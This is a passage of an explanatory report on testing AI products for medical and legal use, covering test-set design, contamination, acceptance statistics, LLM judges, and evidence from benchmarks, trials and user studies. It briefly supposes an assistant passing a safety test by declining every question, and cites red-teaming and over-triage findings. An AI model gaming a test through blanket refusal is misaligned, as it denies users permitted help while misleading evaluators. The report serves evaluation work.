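2. In shadow deployment, the product runs in a live workflow, but its outputs stay hidden from those giving care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians assess the product's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the outputs came from.
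5. In a prospective study, researchers follow the product's use in care, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds these methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of device. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the same as what manufacturers already call verification and validation.

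The developer of the medication assistant could start by testing it on past questions to a hospital's medicines information service, then run a month of shadow deployment, in which pharmacists would answer questions as usual while the developer recorded the assistant's answers without showing them to the pharmacists. This would reveal questions that the test set lacks, but not whether pharmacists would catch the assistant's wrong answers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that for some uses, the FDA thinks tests should measure the person and the AI together.

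The developer must also choose a standard of comparison. For open-ended answers, the FDA mentions a clinical reference standard, the consensus of a qualified panel and the performance of a typical clinician. It also asks whether some products should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review. A product could match a typical clinician and still make errors that a panel would reject, so readers need to know which standard the developer used.

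### Choosing the cases

The developer starts from the dimensions in its scope statement and decides how many cases each part needs. A random sample of real questions gives the best estimate of the overall error rate. The developer then adds extra rare, dangerous questions and reports the results on them separately.

The extra cases distort the overall error rate unless the developer weights the results. Suppose a test has 900 questions, 300 of them about anticoagulants, which account for only 5% of questions in practice. The product gives 12 seriously wrong answers about anticoagulants (4%) and 6 about everything else (1%). The raw error rate is 18 in 900, or 2%. Weighting each group by its share of questions in practice gives an expected rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4%, or 1.15%. The weighted rate is a fair estimate of overall performance, but the errors on anticoagulants barely raise it,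 so those questions need their own acceptance criterion.

Public test sets are a poor substitute for purpose-built release tests. According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), benchmarks typically consist of short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Pharmacists on a ward have no list of answers to choose from. Innolitics reports that the FDA names three problems with public benchmarks: unrepresentative questions, saturation and contamination. Saturation means that most models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them.

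Contamination is the leakage of test questions into training data, which lets a model recall answers that it could not have worked out. The product developer usually cannot search the base model's training data for them, but it can take several precautions:

- It can write new questions, or use real ones from after the base model's training data ends.
- It can change a detail that changes the answer, such as a patient's weight, and compare the scores on the original and altered questions. A sharp fall suggests memorisation, though a steady score does not rule it out.
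- It can keep the release questions away from the staff who adjust the product. A team that fixes each failure and repeats the same test gradually fits the product to that test.
- It can check that the base-model supplier does not train on the test questions it receives, which would contaminate the next version.

The FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold sealed test sets. This would protect buyers from a developer that reuses its test questions without saying so. The agency also asks how developers should account for differences between synthetic cases and real data. Until there is an accepted answer, developers should report results on synthetic and real cases separately.

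### Defining a serious error

A serious error is one that could cause material harm to a patient or client if someone acted on it. Graders need more specific rules, or two of them will treat the same answer differently. For the medication assistant, the developer might count any of these:

- a dose, unit, route or frequency outside the formulary's limits for that patient
- a missing dose reduction for poor kidney or liver function
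- a missing contraindication, or a missing interaction that the formulary tells staff to avoid
- a correct statement about the wrong drug

The words "if someone acted on it" mean that the grader should not pass a tenfold overdose just because a pharmacist would probably notice it. Whether pharmacists do notice such errors needs a separate test.

The developer should count wrong answers rather than individual mistakes, so that three mistakes in one answer count as one failure. The developer should also require a minimum rate of useful answers, because otherwise the assistant could decline all 600 questions and pass with no serious errors.

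### Setting the acceptance criterion

The developer sets the acceptance criterion after deciding how much harm an error could do, how often users would catch it and how often errors happen without the product. The FDA's paper gives little help with setting the criterion. Lenz criticises it for not discussing how to derive acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary, and argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk and assessment. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes.

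For the medication assistant, suppose the developer sets a ceiling of 2% for serious errors and finds 9 in 600 answers. The observed rate is 1.5%. Another 600 questions might have produced 5 errors or 14, so the developer also needs an interval that shows the uncertainty. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.015, n is the number of questions, 600, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.8% to 2.8%, so the estimate is below the 2% ceiling but the upper limit is above it. If the criterion said only "less than 2%", the developer could now choose the reading under which the product passes, so it should state which of the two must be below 2%. For serious errors the upper limit is the better choice, because the test is meant to show that the product is safe enough, and 9 errors in 600 do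 not rule out a rate above 2%.

Under this stricter rule, an assistant whose true error rate is well below the ceiling can still fail a small test. With 600 questions, the assistant would pass only if it made 5 or fewer serious errors. If its true error rate were 1%, half the ceiling, it would pass only about 44% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it could make up to 27 errors, and the same assistant would pass about 95% of the time. A developer that is confident in its product therefore has good reason to pay for the larger test.

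A stricter ceiling on the rate of serious errors requires many test cases, even when the product makes no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no serious error in n independent cases would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at 299 cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs 299 cases if there are no serious errors, or 473 cases if there is one.

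These two figures use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of a mistaken conclusion on the unsafe side. The Wilson interval above is two-sided and splits that risk between its ends. With a one-sided version, the upper limit for 9 errors in 600 would be about 2.6%, which still fails. Even so, the developer should name its method in advance, because the choice could change the result in a closer case.

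The test plan should also fix the number of questions. Suppose a developer would pass a product that made no errors on 299 questions, but after one error would add 174 more, for a total of 473, and pass it if those produced no errors. A product with a true error rate of 1% would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, above the planned limit of 5%. None of these formulas can correct for unrepresentative questions, so a narrow interval from 2,000 easy questions gives a precise estimate only for easy questions.

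### Small groups and changing answers

An overall result is weak evidence about a small group of patients. If 30 of the questions concern people over 80 and the assistant makes no serious error on them, its true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as 9.5%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

A small test can reveal a bad product more easily than it can prove that a product is good. In the invented dialysis test, 7 failures in 60 answers mean that the true error rate is probably at least 6%, so the result is clear. A pass would have been weak evidence, because the test allowed one error, and one error in 60 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.7%. The developer needs hundreds of questions about any group for which it wants to make a strong claim. If it cannot get them, it should publish the count and the interval.

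Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the assistant makes a serious error in 30% of its attempts at a question, a single run has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, and five runs have about an 83% chance. The developer should decide beforehand how many times to run each question and how to count the results. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, it can average the results of each question's runs. For a small set of especially dangerous questions, it can require a safe answer on every run.

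When a developer runs the same 600 questions five times, the 3,000 results are not independent. Entering 3,000 as the sample size in the Wilson formula will therefore produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Testing the finished product

Release tests should use the finished medication assistant, including the filter, the formulary search and the standing instructions, with the settings that hospitals will use. Testers often take the shortcut of sending questions straight to the base model through its programming interface, which can bypass the filter. Graders should see the whole answer as the pharmacist would, with the formulary entry beside it. If the user has to scroll down to find a warning, that is a fault in the product, even if the warning appears in the output file.

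The developer records the version of every component before the run and changes nothing until the run ends. If the developer rewrites the instructions after a failure, the new version needs another test with fresh questions, because the developer has now seen the old ones. After release, an update from the base model's supplier also creates a new version that needs another test.

### Choosing the graders

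In its paper, the FDA calls for graders who are independent of both the product developer and the base-model developer. For the medication assistant, this excludes the developer's pharmacists and any hospital pharmacist who helped write the assistant's instructions. The FDA also calls for scoring rules that are based on guidelines or validated by experts.

Two pharmacists should grade each answer separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The developer should report how often the first two disagreed. If they often disagreed about which errors were serious, the definition was too vague, and the final error rate is less reliable than its interval suggests. Practice grading on questions outside the release set can reveal this problem early.

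### Grading by another language model

Expert grading is slow. At three minutes per answer, two pharmacists who each grade the same 2,000 answers need about 200 hours in total. Many researchers now use a language model as the judge instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies that did so, of which 7 dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

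Judges' agreement with experts varies widely. Simple agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. Correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies. The choice of expert standard can change the result greatly. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the medical concepts it was checking had been altered.

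*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers had validated their LLM judges in 49 studies. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test for bias. The two reviews cover overlapping periods, so their totals should not be added together.

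Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same model family as the product may miss the same errors, so the two will appear to agree. They recommend a judge from another family, or a panel from several families for riskier uses. They also propose pass marks for the judge itself. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the material or the scoring scale changes, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. The researchers describe these figures as starting points that still need validation.

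The judge's rate of agreement with experts is the most misleading figure in a release test, because serious errors are rare. In the test with 9 serious errors in 600 answers, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts 98.5% of the time and find none of the errors. The developer should instead give the judge answers with known serious errors and count how many it catches. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such errors, the judge must catch 59 out of 59. Li, Akhtar and colleagues similarly recommend testing judges on known errors of different severity.

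Spot checks by experts provide less assurance than they seem to. If pharmacists examine 100 answers that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of such answers could still contain a serious error, which is above the test's 2% ceiling.

Experts disagree with one another, which is a fair argument for using automated judges to rate general quality. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite one project in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves, at 0.47 against 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The argument is weaker for a short list of serious errors, where two pharmacists who disagree about a dose, for example, can look it up.

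The FDA's paper does not rule out automated judges. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, quotes it as stating that the expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics reads this as conditional permission, but the FDA cannot give permission through a discussion paper. For now, a developer can sensibly use a model to screen early versions and have people grade the answers that decide the release. Two hundred hours is a modest amount of work for a product that will answer dosing questions in hospitals.

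### Building and grading a legal test set

The same steps apply to the hypothetical case-law assistant, but the right answer to a legal question depends on the place and the date. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a case that closely matches a query's wording but is legally irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it. They therefore treat the date, the jurisdiction and the links between rulings as critical information. A test that scores only an answer's similarity to a reference answer could reward an answer that relies on the overruled case.

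Each test question needs a reference record, which employment lawyers write before anyone sees the assistant's answer. The judgments in this example are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an employer withdraw a discretionary bonus after giving notice of redundancy? |
| Jurisdiction and date | England and Wales, law as at 30 June 2026 |
| Must find | Judgment A (Court of Appeal, 2023), with the relevant paragraphs |
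| Must not treat as current | Judgment B (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2019), which Judgment A overruled |
| Acceptable conclusions | Usually not, unless the contract clearly allows it |
| Serious errors | Relying on Judgment B, reversing the result of Judgment A, or omitting Judgment A |

The record has to come first because a grader who sees three genuine, well-summarised cases may not notice that a fourth is missing. Software can check that each citation exists and matches the right court and date, but a lawyer must decide whether the cited paragraphs support the summary.

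Lawyers will sometimes disagree about the reference answer. Koenecke and colleagues note that complex legal labels can involve concepts that experts dispute. If two lawyers reach different conclusions, a third should decide whether one has made a mistake or the law is unsettled. If the law is unsettled, the record lists the competing authorities, and the assistant passes only if it tells the user about the conflict. Graders then judge whether a competent lawyer could defend the answer on the authorities at that date, even if they would have given different advice themselves.

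Deleting the contested questions would make grading easier and the product look better. Suppose 40 of 400 questions are contested, and the assistant makes serious errors on 8 of them and on 4 of the other 360. Removing the contested questions would lower its serious error rate from 3% to 1.1%. The developer should report results for both groups, since lawyers are especially likely to need research help when the law is unclear.

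Contamination is hard to avoid in law because judgments and commentary on them are public. The base model may be able to summarise a famous case from its training data, without using the collection. To test whether the assistant uses its documents, the developer can include judgments from after the base model's training data ends but before the collection's end date of 30 June 2026. The developer must also recheck every reference record before reusing the set with a later collection, because a new appeal decision can make a previously correct answer seriously wrong.

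## How far test results carry over to real use

A product can pass its release tests and still do badly in use. Test questions are usually clearer than real ones, and a grader judges each answer without seeing what a user would do with it. Studies published since 2025 have measured parts of this gap and help show which claims a developer can base on each kind of evidence.

### Scores on HealthBench

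OpenAI released HealthBench, a broad test of medical answers, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 48,562 scoring criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model grades answers against them.

HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses questions from clinicians' real chats with a model. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, describes how OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525 cases from 26 specialties, including some meant to cause errors. A score on cases selected this way does not estimate how often a product will err in ordinary use. *MDIA* also warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells models.

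In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration published independent scores for 22 current models in *InclusionMed*. The table covers the ten that ranked highest on the paper's overall index, which combines five tests.

| Skill on HealthBench Professional | Median score out of 100 | Lowest and highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 to 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 47.6 to 64.6 |
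| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 38.5 to 63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9 to 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 to 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 to 56.3 |

A score of 47 reflects how well the answers met the physicians' criteria, adjusted for length, not the percentage of answers that were right. Scores for single skills are based on few cases because the five tests in the index together contain only 34 tasks on calculation and 32 on patient communication.

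The low calculation scores are still relevant to a hospital considering the medication assistant (invented). Its developer could write, "Our base model scored 54 out of 100 for medical calculation on HealthBench Professional in November 2026." That result would not justify the claim that the assistant calculates doses reliably. It would not prove the assistant unreliable either, because the collaboration tested the models without a formulary or a filter.

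A card should also name the exact version of the benchmark. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 67.2% on the full HealthBench set, 46.2% on the hard set and 95.7% on the consensus set. According to The Decoder, the hard set has 1,000 especially difficult cases and the consensus set uses only highly validated criteria. A vendor that cited only the consensus score, as "96% on HealthBench", would be telling the truth but could mislead a buyer.

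The unit of scoring also matters. PhysicianBench, another test in the index, gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated patient record system and checks 670 steps. Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 9% of the steps but 38% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if every step is right. A hospital that wants software to complete tasks unaided needs the failure rate for tasks.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers on HealthBench Professional, and two other OpenAI models took the top two places among the ten models in all six named specialties. The scores cannot show whether those two gave the best answers or the judge favoured answers from its own model family.

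### High averages and complete failures

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming 11 models with 690 medical scenarios. Three clinicians prepared the scenarios, which covered nine areas, including medical errors, privacy and fairness. Some contained deliberate complications, such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographics. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people reviewed about 10% of the answers, including all those in high-risk scenarios.

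The average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI. Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest average, 0.973, yet scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged only 0.887 but never scored below 0.53.

Feier and colleagues conclude that variation and worst cases are better guides to clinical reliability than averages. They are right that an average can hide a dangerous answer, but a minimum score is an unreliable replacement because it depends on a single answer, which might differ on another run. It also doesn't measure how often such failures happen, and it doesn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo the safer model. A hospital would learn more from a count of serious errors, with a description of each, than from an average or a minimum.

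The human reviewers made most of their corrections in safety-critical cases, such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts. When grading, GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models under test. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a vendor in this field. The scenarios were synthetic and involved no real patients.

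A result like this would justify saying "We tested 690 difficult scenarios, and the product failed completely on the ones listed below", but not "safe in 97% of cases", because 0.97 is an average score and the scenarios are not a random sample of real questions.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

An Oxford-led experiment provides the clearest evidence that a model's own score can mislead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

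Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Result | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
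| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often left the right condition out of their final answer, even when the model had suggested it. The models also made errors themselves. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

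Neither of two tests without human participants predicted how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the human users with GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

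An exam score supports a claim about knowledge, such as "The base model answered 85% of MedQA questions correctly," but to claim that a product "helps patients decide when to see a doctor," a developer has to test it with people like its intended users.

The experiment is limited because its participants were imagining an illness, its ten scenarios covered common conditions, and its models date from 2024. Other users can gain a great deal from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The evidence for qualified doctors is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians'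 diagnostic reasoning and a later one that found a modest benefit.

The students may have done well partly because someone had already turned the patients' complaints into orderly cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". Benchmark cases usually start with the usable description. Pharmacists describe problems better than most patients, but a tired pharmacist may still forget to mention that the patient is on dialysis.

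### Live use in Kenyan clinics

Three studies examined AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in ordinary care at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The current version reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe.

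The newest and strongest of the three, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

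After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.77, which favoured the tool (1 means no difference). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a smaller improvement.

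The notes did improve. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. The trial would justify saying in the tool's documentation that "Clinicians using the tool in 16 Kenyan clinics wrote better notes, but a trial did not show fewer treatment failures," but it would not justify the claim "Improves patient outcomes."

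The results also don't prove that the tool is safe. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to it among roughly 4,700 patients, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,570. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so a rate that high would mean four or five cases a week.

An earlier and larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. It compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

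Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, a potential conflict of interest. A subtler problem is that the physicians judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce the errors reviewers find more than it improves care. When language models graded the same visits, the measured benefits were even larger, including 22% fewer treatment errors, so a developer who relied on those grades would have overstated the result.

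The oldest evidence covers an earlier version of the tool, from July to September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them and contained invented or inaccurate information in 3.4%. The physicians also found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%, most often an unsuitable medicine. Sixty-seven of these 115 recommendations reached the clinician's final notes at least in part, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

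The 99% and 7.8% figures describe the same set of answers. An answer can generally follow the guidelines and still include an unsuitable drug, so a card that reported only agreement with guidelines would be accurate but dangerously incomplete.

These findings apply to particular versions of one tool in a private urban network that already audited its clinicians' work. A hospital in Leeds could reasonably conclude from them that better notes are achievable, but not that it would see the same error rates.

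### Legal research and other legal work

Legal products have no comparable body of live trials. The evidence comes from test questions, and vendors produce some of it themselves.

*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes a test of CoCounsel Legal, a product of Alexander's employer, Thomson Reuters. Experienced attorneys reviewed its performance on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. Complex tasks are closer to a lawyer's work than exam questions are, but the vendor chose these tasks, and there were only 50. Even a product that completed all 50 correctly could have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

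The most detailed independent comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI. It tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

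The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored 6 points higher on average for their sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searches the open web while legal products often search only their own collections. The case-law assistant (invented), whose collection ends on 30 June 2026, would have the same weakness.

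Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. The lawyers had a lower average score than the AI products, but they did better on four of the ten question types and had fewer answers that scored zero. A firm that worries most about completely wrong answers might therefore prefer the lawyers. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers sometimes lost marks for leaving out elements of the reference answer.

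Alexi's press release reported 80% accuracy against 71% for the lawyers, which is a fair use of the study. It also put Alexi 8% ahead of ChatGPT in the likelihood of citing valid primary law and claimed that this lowers a firm's malpractice risk, but the study measured answers to test questions, and nobody measured malpractice. The release adds that ChatGPT's non-response rate was four times as high. That ratio comes from 8 non-responses by ChatGPT and 2 by Alexi, out of 200 questions, and ChatGPT often still gave a partial answer.

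A model card could say, "In July 2025, independent graders gave our answers to 200 US research questions an average accuracy score of 80%." It should add that the questions had no follow-ups and usually named the jurisdiction to search, which made the task easier than ordinary research.

An earlier study, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, covered seven other tasks. An automated grader checked each answer against points from a reference answer supplied by law firms.

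| Task | Lawyers | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 70.1% | Harvey, 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | Harvey, 77.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | Harvey, 75.1% |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | Harvey, 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | Harvey, 65.0% |
| Research in US company filings | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% |

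Harvey outperformed lawyers on document questions but not on redlining, so a claim that it "outperforms lawyers" should name the task. A tool that scores well on a task can still be weak at part of it. The tools extracted single clauses well, but when a question called for three separate disclaimers of warranty, none of them found all three. A lawyer who had seen a tool extract single clauses correctly might not think to check for missing ones.

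Both studies probably overstate how well products on the market perform, because vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the tasks in the February report. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were absent from the October study.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to leading research tools that their makers had promoted as avoiding or sharply reducing hallucinations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4 on its own.

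All of these products have changed since, so the figures are out of date. Buyers also cannot measure progress by comparing these figures with the 80% accuracy in the Vals study, because the questions and scoring differed. The results are still useful for judging how products are described. Retrieval from a legal database can support the claim "Every citation links to a judgment in our collection", if tests confirm it, but not the claim "hallucination-free".

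### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are faster and cheaper to run than studies with people. A developer can run the same questions on 20 models in a few days and repeat them after every change. In the InclusionMed tests, one run of one task cost an average of $1.68 with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 6 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4o, needed 103 clinicians and thousands of patients, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared.

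Models have also improved. OpenAI reports that scores on the full HealthBench set rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5. By late 2026, eight models of very different sizes scored so close together on HealthBench that the InclusionMed Collaboration left the benchmark out of its index. The Oxford experiment is therefore old evidence about current chatbots.

Studies that look realistic can mislead too. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), other researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios and found that changing only the required answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case. They also traced much of the apparent failure in free conversation to the step where a grader converts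 the model's prose into an urgency level. Developers who report a triage failure rate should therefore describe the answer format and the grading method.

These points weaken the older figures more than they weaken the argument for testing with users. In the Oxford experiment, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could have helped only a little. Newer models might do better by asking for what the user left out. But in *InclusionMed*'s analysis of HealthBench Professional, gathering and clarifying information was the weakest of eight scoring areas for seven of the ten leading models.

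For the medication assistant, a benchmark is a sensible way to choose between base models and to notice when an update makes one worse. Its developer could then focus the more expensive testing on the weakness suggested by both the benchmark and the experiment. In that testing, pharmacists would ask the finished product questions in their own words, and the developer would record how often it asks about kidney function when they forget to mention it.

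## Setting and testing refusal and escalation

Users may ask about subjects outside the product's stated scope, such as children, poisonings or Scottish law, so the developer must also decide how the product will respond. It can decline, answer the part it has evidence for and say that it lacks evidence for the rest, ask for missing information, or escalate by directing the user to urgent help or a qualified person.

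The choice of response depends on how quickly harm could follow and whether one more fact would bring the question into scope. The table gives the reasons for each response in three situations that might arise with the invented products.

| Response | Suspected overdose on a ward | Dose for a patient whose kidney function is unknown | Employment question that may concern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
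| Decline | Keeps an untested dose out of an emergency, but is unsafe without a referral | Suits excluded patients, such as children | Avoids advice based on the wrong law |
| Answer in part | Can repeat brief first steps that the hospital has approved | Gives the standard dose and states that it assumes normal kidney function | Gives the English cases and states that Scottish law may differ |
| Ask | Worth the delay only if the reply changes whom to call | Often best, because one test result may settle the dose | Often best if the user has not named a jurisdiction |
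| Escalate | Best first response, to the emergency team or a poisons service | Suits dialysis patients, who may need a kidney specialist | Suits a live dispute, which needs a Scottish lawyer |

### Emergencies and borderline cases

In an emergency, the referral should come first and be short, because users can miss it in a long answer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT gave self-care advice, then a long list of warning signs, and finally asked the questions that should have come near the start.

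The researchers then tested 11 models at 269 points in medical cases. At each point, the right response was to ask a question, advise self-care, suggest an ordinary appointment or send the patient to urgent care. They instructed the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Even so, when the right response was to ask a question, only 33.5% of answers asked one.

A product's questions are useful only if it can act on the replies. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) studied emergency triage tools for patients. One system calculated urgency from a fixed set of case details, so nothing it learned in conversation could change its rating. It rated 45.1% of the most urgent patients at least two levels too low on a five-level scale. Another system named meningitis in all 20 runs of one case but rated the patient one level too low every time. Graders should therefore score the action the product recommends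 as well as the dangers it mentions.

Clear emergencies are an easy test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 94.4% accuracy on emergencies but only 19.6% at an intermediate level of urgency, where four of the chatbots got all 28 cases wrong. Chatbots can also overstate urgency. Hua and colleagues cite Ramaswamy's finding that ChatGPT Health did so in 64.8% of cases that patients could manage at home. Needless urgent referrals add to crowding, and staff who see too many low-value alerts may start to ignore them.

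Graders should agree on the right response before the test, because it is sometimes debatable. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* notes that Ramaswamy's figure for missed emergencies came from only four written cases. One described an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences, and the clinician who reviewed it doubted that emergency care was the only defensible answer.

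### Doses and jurisdictions

Dosing and legal questions often leave out the fact that decides the answer. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting large models, includes a test in which each legal question is missing one to six necessary facts. In one, a goat injures two farmhands, but the question omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. The model must identify the gaps, and the scoring penalises a missed gap more than an unnecessary query. The developer of the medication assistant could write similar questions by removing kidney function, weight or pregnancy from real ones.

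A model that does not ask which country a question concerns may assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics about public rules and services without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used US rules. The topics were phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", so the figure does not estimate how often a model would answer a lawyer's question wrongly, but it is still a warning to developers whose standing instructions tell the product to be direct. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location or stating the scope of the answer, and the case-law assistant could do either.

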